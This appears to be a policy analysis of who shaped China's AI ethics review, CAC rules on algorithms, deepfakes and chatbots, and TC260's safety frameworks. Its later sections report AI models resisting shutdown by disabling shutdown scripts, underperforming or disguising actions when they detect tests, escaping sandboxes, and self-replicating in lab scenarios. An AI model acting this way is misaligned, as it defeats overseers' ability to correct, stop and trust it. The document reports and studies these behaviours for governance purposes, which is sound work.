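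5. The authority appoints at least five experts, none of them from the committee that did the first review. They have 30 days to check whether that review was lawful and reasonable, and approval needs two thirds of the panel. The committee then makes the final decision on the basis of their opinion.
6. If the project goes ahead, the university registers it on a national platform, and the committee checks on it again at least every six months or so. It can suspend or stop the work if the risks change.

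If the committee refuses, it must give reasons. The laboratory has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. The measures provide for no appeal to an outside body. If the laboratory goes ahead anyway, the university has the main responsibility for investigating. A higher authority investigates when the university itself is suspected.

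The other two entries on the list for re-examination are systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and models or programs that can mobilise public opinion. All three entries come almost unchanged from the 2023 appendix. None depends on how capable a model is or whether it could help someone build a weapon.

Under a large exception, outside experts need not re-examine recommendation algorithms, deepfake tools or generative AI services that already go through registration or approval, provided that process includes ethical requirements. In its explanation of the measures, MIIT presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. Avoiding duplicate checks makes sense, but the CAC's checks concentrate on content, so a powerful chatbot could skip the outside panel without anyone having closely examined its more dangerous abilities.

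### "Always under human control"

In 2019 both groups of experts asked for AI to be "controllable". The 2021 norms went further and said: "Ensure that AI is always under human control." The sentence comes at the end of a passage about people's right to refuse AI services, to stop dealing with an AI at any time and to shut a system down. So it was partly about consumer choice. (The translation in AGORA has "meaningful human control", but the Chinese has no word for "meaningful".)

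In October 2023 Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules that contains almost the same sentence. Sheehan wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that the sentence echoed the 2021 norms and turned one ministry's soft law into a principle endorsed by the top leadership.

Xi has continued to use the phrase. It appears in China's official account of his talks with Trump in September 2026, as Stan reported in *'Always under human control'* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Xi again called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An article on Fudan University's website quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control "at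 all times", then discusses models that can reportedly attack critical infrastructure.

The leadership seems to have adopted the principle and to like it as a diplomatic message. This probably helps Chinese experts at home, since they can quote Xi when they argue for stricter controls.

It is much harder to say where Xi's speechwriters got the phrase, because it is short and diplomats had argued about human control of autonomous weapons for years before 2021. The phrase also does not show that Xi worries about AI escaping its developers. Sheehan noted that when Chinese leaders said AI must be "controllable" in earlier years, the context suggested national control over the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two leaders had agreed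 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That is a separate problem, because an army could have an officer approve every strike while a company elsewhere lost control of its model.

Xue Lan's own view is clearer. In an October 2023 paper co-signed with Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Xue warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. But this doesn't show what the whole committee meant when it wrote the norms in 2021.

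The sentence has had less influence on domestic procedure. It does not appear in the 2026 measures, where the closest provision is a check on whether users can intervene in a system's "basic operation". That check suits the chemical plant, but a committee could not use it to judge whether an advanced model might deceive its operators or resist being shut down. China's standards committee TC260 has dealt with those risks more directly.

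### Do the committees change research?

The best evidence so far is the rules themselves and MIIT's statements about them, and neither shows how often a committee has made a laboratory change its plans. In its explanation of April 2026, MIIT acknowledged that AI companies lacked technical means, complete standards and tools for ethics governance. A month later, more than two years after the 2023 measures took effect, it started a pilot programme to explore how to carry out the reviews in practice. The programme covers the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, as Xinhua reported in *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

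The design of the review system gives some reason to expect that review will be a formality. Applicants assess their own risks, and the committee that judges them belongs to an institution that usually wants the project to succeed. Even the outside panel that reviews listed projects must take account of "the requirements of technology development" and China's actual situation. But the committees include outsiders and can stop work in progress, and the panel can block a project that a university has approved. People may also drop or change risky plans before they apply, an effect that review records would not show.

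My guess is that most reviews are currently a formality, and that the outside panels are the most likely exception. Figures on refusals, required changes and suspensions would settle much of this. Institutions have to register every approved project on the re-examination list and report on their committee's work each year, but the measures don't require them to register refusals separately.

### How much did the experts change?

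The committee's texts came out at least two years before the binding measures, early enough to have influenced them. The timing is weak evidence that they did, because the State Council had already announced in 2017 that ethical norms were coming.

The wording of later rules is better evidence of what became of the committee's principles. Five of the six basic requirements in the 2021 norms became headings for review in the 2026 national measures. Those measures cite the 2022 opinions and the law on scientific progress, but don't name the 2021 norms. Chongqing copied the committee's classification of AI activities and cited its source.

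Xue's committee wrote and issued its own two texts. The published measures of 2023 and 2026 list the ministries and academies that issued them but no individual drafters, so it is unclear whether committee members were involved.

China would probably have ethics review of AI even if the committee had never met, because Party leaders ordered better ethics governance for all of science and the procedure was already taking shape around medicine and biology. The experts more likely influenced what reviewers look for. Their sentence on human control may have had a larger effect by shaping how Xi talks about AI abroad, but no public record shows how it got into the 2023 initiative, and it is not yet a requirement in ethics review.

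## Who shaped the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots?

The CAC, China's internet regulator, issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, on deepfakes in 2022 and on chatbots in 2023. All three grew out of the Communist Party's wish to control what people see online, a problem the CAC knew about without help from academics. Outsiders had more effect on the details. A magazine article led to protections for delivery workers, the technology company Tencent supplied the name of the deepfake rule, and critics in companies and universities probably helped to soften the chatbot rule.

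### News apps and delivery workers

Recommendation algorithms choose which news, videos or products each user sees. They became a political problem in December 2016, when Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, gave an interview about Toutiao, then China's most popular news app. Zhang said that the app should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied within weeks that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

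Sheehan traced "algorithmic recommendation", the term in the rule's title, back to this episode. Until Toutiao, the party could always hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence. The final rule therefore requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy" and to manually adjust lists of hot topics to suit the authorities.

In early 2019 the CAC asked the industry alliance led by CAICT to set up a committee on AI and online content to provide technical help. Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences were partners. In its first year the committee drafted a pledge for companies and technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance. The pledge included respect for users' right to choose, and the 2021 rule let users turn recommendations off. But the CAC had put a vaguer "right to make selections" into another regulation in December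 2019, so the committee may have been working from the CAC's own ideas.

In December 2020, the party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the internet issues that needed legislation, after the CAC had pushed for it.

The protections for delivery workers have a different history. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", about the two companies that controlled 98% of China's food delivery market. Their algorithms had cut delivery times so far that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The article drew heavily on sociologists who had surveyed riders for years, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Zheng Guanghai of Central China Normal University. Their research built on American work on algorithms and culture.

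The article went viral, and state media joined the criticism. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Seven agencies then told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm". The CAC's draft rule in August required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers scheduled by algorithms.

Advisers who helped with the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for these provisions. This is unusually direct evidence of what prompted a Chinese regulation, and the advisers were crediting a magazine rather than themselves. The sociologists deserve part of the credit because the article depended on their work. But their research had been available for years without producing a rule, and the CAC, which monitors online discussion, reacted to the public anger. Officials were much less willing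 to hear the same complaints from the workers themselves, and police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes.

Other government bodies also added clauses. Unlike the draft, the final rule banned the use of algorithms for unfair competition, probably because the antitrust regulator had joined as a signatory.

### How deepfakes became "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with one actress's face replaced by another's. The video went viral, and the user apologised and removed it within two days. In April a subcommittee of the legislature proposed changing the civil code to ban the use of technology to fake a person's likeness. The subcommittee said that "some ministries" had raised the subject of face-swapping.

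Zao, a face-swapping app, came out in August and within days was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. In November, the CAC and two other agencies issued a regulation that required conspicuous labels on fake audio and video made with deep learning. Sheehan thinks the regulation was probably a hurried response to Zao. It was vague about what it covered, so from January 2020 the CAICT-led committee collected companies' examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes.

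Much of the early Chinese discussion of deepfakes relied on American sources. The first article on the subject that Sheehan found in state media, from August 2018, described a Pentagon research project on detecting fake videos. Almost every early article cited American research, and one cited a video by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's employer. These citations show where Chinese journalists looked for information, but Sheehan doesn't trace any clause of the deepfake rule to a foreign text.

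Tencent had a commercial interest in the rules. Its games, film studio and streaming service could all use AI-generated media, which a strict rule on "deepfakes" might have covered. In May 2020 its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, published a report in which it called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The institute acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference but warned governments against rushing to regulate.

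The Central Committee still used the word "deepfakes" in December 2020. The CAC's January 2022 draft had "deep synthesis" in its title and did not use "deepfakes". Nobody has shown how the new term got into the draft. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up after others had started using it.

Regulators had been worrying mainly about swapped faces, but Tencent's report described all kinds of generated media to show how useful they were. The final rule covers text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, a breadth Tencent may have regretted. Sheehan suggests that the report may have helped produce a milder rule with a wider reach, but that regulators might have been planning a wide one anyway.

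No academic has a comparable place in the documented history of this rule.

### Registry, labels and security assessments

The algorithm registry is still in use, though the worries that led to it have faded. Under the 2021 rule, companies must file information within ten working days of starting a service if its algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The public sees only a simple description, but the CAC also collects lists of training datasets and the company's own report on the algorithm's security.

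There are three possible sources for the registry:

- Chinese bureaucratic habit. The state keeps registers of everything from building projects to the colour of cars, and the CAC had opened one for blockchains in 2019.
- Liu Deliang, a legal scholar. In 2016 a student died after a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a registry nobody could tell whether Baidu had altered its results for money. This is the earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found.
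- New York City. During the CAC's consultations on the 2021 rule, an expert pointed to the city's new directory of algorithms used by its agencies. The public entries look similar, but New York's directory lets citizens check on the government, while China's covers companies.

Sheehan doesn't choose between these accounts. I think the CAC most likely took the form from existing registers and got the idea of applying it to algorithms from scholars, either Liu or the expert who knew about New York.

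The other two devices came from the CAC itself. Security assessments date from its 2018 provisions on online services that can influence public opinion, and labels date from the November 2019 regulation. The deepfake rule extended both, and the chatbot rule refers to the earlier texts. Reusing earlier rules helped the CAC write the chatbot draft quickly, as Sheehan pointed out in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of comments from specialists outside the Chinese government.

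The registry became much stricter in 2023. Officials began accepting a filing only once they were satisfied with the model, so registration worked rather like a licence. In October a draft standard set out tests to pass before registration. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of a model's answers to sensitive questions had to be acceptable. The change came from the way officials ran the system, as the July 2023 rule had not ordered it.

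### The chatbot draft and its critics

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC finalised the deepfake rule. The rule technically covered generated text, but its drafters were thinking of fake videos. Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, noted in the DigiChina collection that censors could not control chatbots by blocking keywords, because a chatbot writes a new answer to every question.

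The CAC published its draft on April 11, 2023, and took comments until May 10. The critics objected to several things:

- Truth. The draft required output to be "true and accurate" and made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, then also on OpenAI's board, expected Chinese developers to struggle to assemble enough data under such a rule. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, wrote that models learn patterns and can't tell what is true. According to Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, Chinese companies and lawyers doubted that it was technically possible to ensure accurate data.
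- Liability. Kang Tianxiong, a legal scholar at the Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argued in China Daily's *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023) that providers should not have to review the legality of everything their systems generate. Toner had a narrower worry, about developers who let other companies build on their models and would have to answer for what those companies did.
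- Personal data. Chen Zhi of the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development reported doubts about whether developers could really get consent from everyone whose information is in the training data.
- Security assessments. Seven Chinese scholars, whom Sun and Zeng do not name, proposed assessing only services that could actually influence public opinion or mobilise people.
- The need for a new rule at all. Wang Ran of Tianjin University Law School found the draft so similar to existing rules that another one seemed doubtful, according to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*.

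While some experts wanted a softer text, Liu Feng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, writing in the same China Daily feature as Kang, asked for more standards and for technology that prevents harmful output.

The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

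| Subject | April draft | July final text | Critics of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: mentions research and development, with no exemptions | Art. 2: exempts research and in-house use not offered to the public | Toner |
| Output | Art. 4: must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4: "effective measures" to increase accuracy | Kimball Chen |
| Training data | Art. 7: provider ensures accuracy and diversity | Art. 7: "effective measures" to increase them | Toner, Chinese companies and lawyers |
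| Security assessment | Art. 6: every public service, before launch | Art. 17: only services that can sway opinion or mobilise people | Seven Chinese scholars |
| Banned output | Art. 15: prevent repetition within three months | Art. 14: stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline | – |
| Liability | Art. 5: provider responsible as producer | Art. 9: still responsible as producer | Kang, Toner |
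| Personal data | Art. 7: consent or another legal basis | Art. 7: the same | Chen Zhi |
| Addiction | Art. 10: protect all users | Art. 10: protect minors | – |
| Fines | Art. 20: up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | Art. 21: no separate fine | – |
| Political content | Art. 4: must reflect Core Socialist Values | Art. 4: the same, and now binds users too | – |

The final text also dropped a clause requiring providers to ask for users' real identities. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, took this to mean that people could technically use chatbots anonymously. That seems wrong, because the deepfake rule, which covers generated text, already required real-name registration.

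### Whose objections succeeded?

The complaints about truth and training data, which many people had made, succeeded. The three requests from individual Chinese scholars had little effect. Providers are still responsible as producers, the consent clause barely changed, and the CAC went ahead with the rule that Wang thought unnecessary. The final definition of a provider also still includes developers who supply other companies, despite Toner's worry about them.

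Of the published suggestions, the seven scholars' proposal matches the final text most closely. The match is less impressive because the threshold they proposed was already in the 2021 rule and the CAC's 2018 provisions, so they were asking the CAC to return to its own test. The change probably made little difference to the companies behind the big chatbots, which could hardly claim that their products had no influence on public opinion.

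Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers who compared the two versions, wrote that the CAC had substantially revised the text in response to feedback from the public consultation. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng linked several changes to companies such as Baidu, SenseTime and Megvii, legal experts, and research institutes under bodies such as MIIT. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) said that consultation with the industry was the likely reason for the lighter burden on providers, including the removal of the three-month deadline. This is plausible, because companies had the most to lose from that deadline, which would have forced them to keep retraining old models.

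None of these accounts separates the scholars' influence from the companies'.

### Did economic policy change instead?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, offers a rival explanation. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), she argues that the Chinese state never had much reason to be strict with AI companies, since it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. By 2023 the economy was in a slump and American export controls were limiting China's access to advanced chips. On this view, the government used the final rule mainly to signal its support for the industry. Zhang's explanation deserves extra weight because she anticipated the result in "China Has Too Much Invested in AI to Smother Its Development", an article published in May 2023, two months before the final text.

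However, most of these conditions already existed when the CAC wrote its strict April draft. In December 2022, officials had named AI development an economic priority for 2023 (Fortune, 2023). So the economy can't fully explain why the July text was milder.

The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in signing the final version, including the NDRC, the economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The China Project noted that these two were listed above MIIT and the police ministry, and took this as a sign of a new emphasis on innovation. The final text also adds articles on sharing computing power and opening up public data, which look more like the work of economic planners than of a censor.

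The CAC approved its text internally on May 23, according to Sun and Zeng, only 13 days after the comment period closed. It did not publish the rule until July 13, the day after Premier Li Qiang met internet companies to encourage them. Li's meeting may explain when the rule came out, but it is unlikely to explain most of the changes. The other agencies could still have asked for edits after May 23, since the CAC normally circulates a revised text to them before publishing the final one.

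I think economic policy made officials willing to relax the rule, and the critics showed them which requirements no company could meet. The CAC would not have learned that a language model can't guarantee the truth just from wanting to help the industry. The political controls stayed in place despite both pressures, and the final text even added a ban on content that harms "the nation's image".

### Applying the four tests

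The tests of timing, wording, drafting and difference give mixed results for the four clauses or devices with the best-documented outside origins:

| Clause or device | Possible source | Timing | Wording | Drafting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of delivery workers | *Renwu*, using sociologists' research | A year earlier | Same problems, different language | Advisers confirm the link | Probably large |
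| The term "deep synthesis" | Tencent Research Institute | 20 months earlier | Unusual and identical | No record | Changed the name, perhaps the scope |
| Algorithm registry | Liu Deliang, or an expert citing New York | Five years earlier for Liu | Specific, but registers are common in China | One expert raised New York in consultations | Unclear |
| Narrower security assessments | Seven scholars | Unclear whether before May 23 | Close, but from the CAC's own rules | No record | Probably small |

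Journalists have the strongest single case for having influenced the rules, and Tencent's wording most clearly matches that of the rules. The evidence for academics is weaker than their reputation suggests. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan named Sun Ping, Zhang Linghan, Liang Zheng and Xue Lan as notable contributors to China's debates on AI governance. But in his detailed history of the first two rules, he traces only Sun's research to a particular clause, which it influenced through a magazine.

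The public record probably understates what academics did. The CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation. It asks some of them to write parts of the text, sometimes in a formal drafting group whose members it doesn't always announce. Academics therefore probably influenced how the rules work, but there is little sign that they decided what the CAC would regulate.

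## How did loss of control enter China's safety frameworks and standards?

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, included this danger in its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and expanded on it in the 2025 and 2026 versions. Companies don't have to follow any of the three versions. University and laboratory experts had raised the danger earlier and helped with at least one version, but bodies close to the CAC, the internet regulator, organised the work. The committee is now turning the frameworks into technical standards and has made much more progress on labelling AI-generated content than on loss of control.

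### From a distant scenario to a fault in current models

In Framework 1.0, released on September 9, 2024, TC260 divided risks into those inherent in AI and those that arise when people use it. The contents page in *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists only these two groups. TC260 described loss of control as a future scenario in which AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

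TC260 kept this list in Framework 2.0, published on September 15, 2025, and added a possible cause, which Jiang (2025) translated in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* as "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence". It moved the scenario to a third group, "derivative" risks, which also covered unemployment, data centres' use of electricity and water, and emotional dependence on chatbots. (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* dates this group to version 1.0, which seems to be a mistake.) TC260 also added a governing principle on preventing loss of control.

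The biggest change came on September 14, 2026, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 now lists several kinds of uncontrolled behaviour as model faults, grouped with hallucinations. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or bypass security measures. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

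A box in the text describes three kinds of reported incident:

- Some models went on working after users told them to shut down, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or disguised what they had done in order to get a better evaluation.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and got into real systems outside it.

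TC260 wrote that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI and whether safety tests work. It added in the preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself in an accelerating loop, and that people should watch whether the technology will advance beyond their ability to foresee and control it.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
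| Self-replication and power-seeking | Possible in future | Possible after a leap in intelligence | Escape from human control is a derivative risk; models may also take permissions and resources |
| Sudden gains in capability | Not in the scenario | Possible cause of loss of control | Progress may outrun human foresight |
| Self-improvement | Not in the scenario | Not in the scenario | Signs already visible |
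| Deceiving evaluators | Not in the scenario | Not in the scenario | Reported in some models |
| Refusing shutdown | Not in the scenario | Not in the scenario | Reported in some models |

This matters because engineers can test whether a model disables a shutdown script or performs worse when it detects that it is being evaluated, but they can do little with a warning that AI may become self-aware.

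Loss of control is still one of many risks in Framework 3.0, which also covers biased training data, injuries caused by robots and, as a supply-chain risk, export controls by "individual countries". TC260 still calls innovation and development the "first priority", and describes the prevention of risks as the starting point and goal of governance. It recommends a tolerant attitude to research and supervised trials that leave room for mistakes. But it also calls for work on agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, in the same paragraph as the "first priority".

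### What should developers do?

The advice in Framework 1.0 was fairly general. Geopolitechs compared that version to a declaration and 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures arranged by stage. For example, a company should be able to go back to an earlier version of a model during development, check outside tools for weaknesses before launch, and keep logs once the system is running.

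*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines how TC260 paired risks with technical countermeasures in version 2.0 of its framework. TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" to prevent loss of control in extreme situations. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, it put human control first and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. It also suggested leaving sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training to prevent the use of AI to build weapons.

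Some of the countermeasures were weak. TC260 warned that criminals could turn open-source models into "malicious models", but it proposed only to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Sheehan and Singer called this unsatisfying. The emergency switch helps only if the model can't interfere with it, and by 2026 TC260 itself was reporting models that had disabled their shutdown scripts.

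For version 3.0, TC260 wrote a separate appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It also wants companies to build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal, as China National Radio reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("Framework 3.0 focuses on these areas"). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the institutes that worked on the text, described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators make spot checks.

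Much of that system doesn't exist yet. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, another institute that worked on 3.0, told the same broadcaster that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails (controls that block harmful output or actions). These tests are probably easier to design than one that detects whether a model behaves well only while someone is watching.

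### Who held the pen?

The CAC guided the project throughout but put a different body in charge of each version. TC260 led the work on version 1.0 and collected suggestions from across the AI field, according to Geopolitechs. For 2.0, China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text, according to the CAC's official notice. CNCERT normally deals with cyberattacks and software vulnerabilities. Sheehan and Singer describe both CNCERT and TC260 as organisations under the CAC.

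The official notice for 3.0, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("Framework 3.0 released"), lists TC260 as the organiser again. It names two bodies that did the research and drafting, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, and mentions other research institutes and companies only in general terms.

Outside experts contributed to version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer reported that its acknowledgements include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies. They name only two contributors, Alibaba and Huawei, and do not identify who suggested the clauses on loss of control.

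Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary on version 2.0 of the framework for the CAC's website, calling its focus on human control a "major leap". Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology also wrote a commentary, describing the discussion of extreme risks as one of the most important updates. Both articles are expert interpretations, so they aren't evidence that either scholar helped write the framework.

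By version 3.0, safety specialists had a more formal position. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, was chairing TC260's AI Safety Working Group. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) announced that the group had also admitted Concordia AI. Zhou or Concordia AI could have commented on drafts, but the official notice doesn't mention the working group.

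Geopolitechs argues that many academic debates on AI governance have had limited influence on policy, and that the CAC keeps its own influence through TC260's yearly updates. This fairly describes who is in charge, but experts may still have influenced the content, because a regulator that specialises in online information needs somebody to explain how a model might deceive its evaluators.

Another possibility is that the CAC wrote the passages mainly to impress foreigners. TC260 publishes the frameworks in both Chinese and English, and version 3.0 appeared shortly before Xi's September talks with Trump. Sheehan and Singer considered this explanation for version 2.0 and concluded that the main audience was domestic. The CAC had released that version during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and TC260 had already begun turning the first version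 into domestic standards.

### How a framework becomes a standard

TC260 first publishes a framework that describes risks and outlines how to address them. It then lists the standards it would need, invites organisations to draft them, publishes the drafts for comment and adopts the final texts. Regulators can check companies against these standards, even the voluntary ones.

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan listing 24 current and future standards. AI Safety in China (2025) reports that the plan proposed new standards on loss of control, alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend), risk assessment and agents. One was a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though it was unclear whether drafting had begun. Standards for labelling AI-generated content, also on the plan, were final and in effect by October 2025.

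The CAC had required labels in some form since 2019, companies knew how to make them, and an inspector can see whether a label is there. Nobody yet has an equally simple way to check whether a powerful model would resist its operators, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that officials don't care.

Framework 2.0 led to a standard for grading risks, which TC260 invited organisations to help draft ten days after releasing the framework. TC260 defined five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. These criteria suit a chatbot in a hospital better than a very capable model that is still in a laboratory. Such a model has few users and no application yet, so its grade would depend almost entirely on its intelligence.

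In March 2026, the AI Safety Working Group took over this work from the committee's group for new technologies, which had also dealt with subjects such as quantum computing. The new group has vice-chairs from CAICT, CNCERT, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a research institute of the police ministry. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

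TC260's list of priorities for 2026 is more cautious than Zhou's speech. AI Safety in China gives six items:

1. grading the safety of AI applications
2. assessing how mature an organisation's safety work is
3. services that imitate human relationships
4. agents
5. guardrails
6. data security and personal information

Loss of control isn't a separate item, but the work on agents and guardrails could cover part of it. TC260's spring 2026 report on agents shows what this may look like. It describes 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the threats are everyday ones, such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, but the countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

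MIIT also has its own AI standards committee, set up in December 2024. In March 2025 the committee published a draft plan that included interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers) and the safety of agents, with most work due in two to three years. If one ministry's committee isn't interested in an idea, experts can therefore take it to the other's.

### The emergency guide and the rules on agents

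A week after Framework 2.0, TC260 published a guide for companies on responding to AI emergencies. It covers harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and sorts incidents into four levels of severity. If a chatbot leaked the sensitive personal data of a very large number of people, the company's response team would classify this as a major incident, the second-highest level. It would then suspend the service or retrain the model, report to the regulator, and afterwards review what went wrong.

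The guide has no category for loss of control, as the newsletter AI Safety in China pointed out. If a model escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, the team would probably have to treat it as an ordinary cyberattack. AI Safety in China argued that the reporting channels could still be useful for more extreme incidents later. That seems right, but a team following the guide would look for the attacker and might not think to check whether its own model was still running elsewhere.

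The CAC and two other agencies dealt with uncontrolled behaviour more directly in their May 2026 opinions on AI agents, naming "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. They said developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Because these are only opinions, their effect on companies depends on later rules and standards, although the Straits Times writes that the document "requires" these measures.

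### What is binding, and who runs the tests?

| Document | Date | Loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | 2024–2026 | A future scenario, then also reported incidents | Voluntary |
| TC260's standards plan | January 2025 | New standards proposed | Draft work plan |
| Emergency guide | September 2025 | Not covered | Practice guide |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | Not covered | Law, but no new duties for developers |
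| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | A category of tests | None |
| MIIT's ethics review measures | April 2026 | Check that people can intervene in a system's basic operation | Binding |
| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | A named security risk | Instructions to officials |

The only binding check in the table is in ethics review. None of these documents requires a model to pass a loss-of-control test before release.

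CAICT explained why it ranked loss of control low in a 58-page report in November 2025, which proposed setting priorities by a harm's severity, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated data leaks by industry chatbots a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It rated self-awareness and loss of control in human-level AI "medium-low" because it thought them extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

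This ranking is now out of date. Ten months later, TC260 described models that resist shutdown and break out of tests. These incidents are far from catastrophic, but "unlikely in the near term" no longer fits every form of the problem. CAICT itself added loss of control to its benchmark less than three months after the report, but its first results for 2026 covered agents on phones and other devices. Many of these agents did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

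CAICT tests in detail when it considers a risk urgent. For the November report, it examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT therefore has the skills for serious safety testing, and its choice of subjects reflects official priorities. CAICT itself acknowledged that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

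Laboratories and independent groups have done more on loss of control. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether 21 language models would copy themselves without being told to. The scenarios included a sudden rise in demand and a cut in the model's operating resources. The researchers checked whether each model saw a need to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a working copy and confirmed that the copy had achieved its aim. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The researchers designed the scenarios to give the models a reason to copy themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often copying would happen in ordinary use.

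Concordia AI evaluates leading models on its own monitoring platform. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after a platform update, it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Did the experts put it there?

Some scientists' warnings came before the frameworks and could have influenced them. In March 2024, six months before version 1.0, Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" for AI. Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, or mislead its designers and regulators about its abilities. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which later produced the Venice statement.

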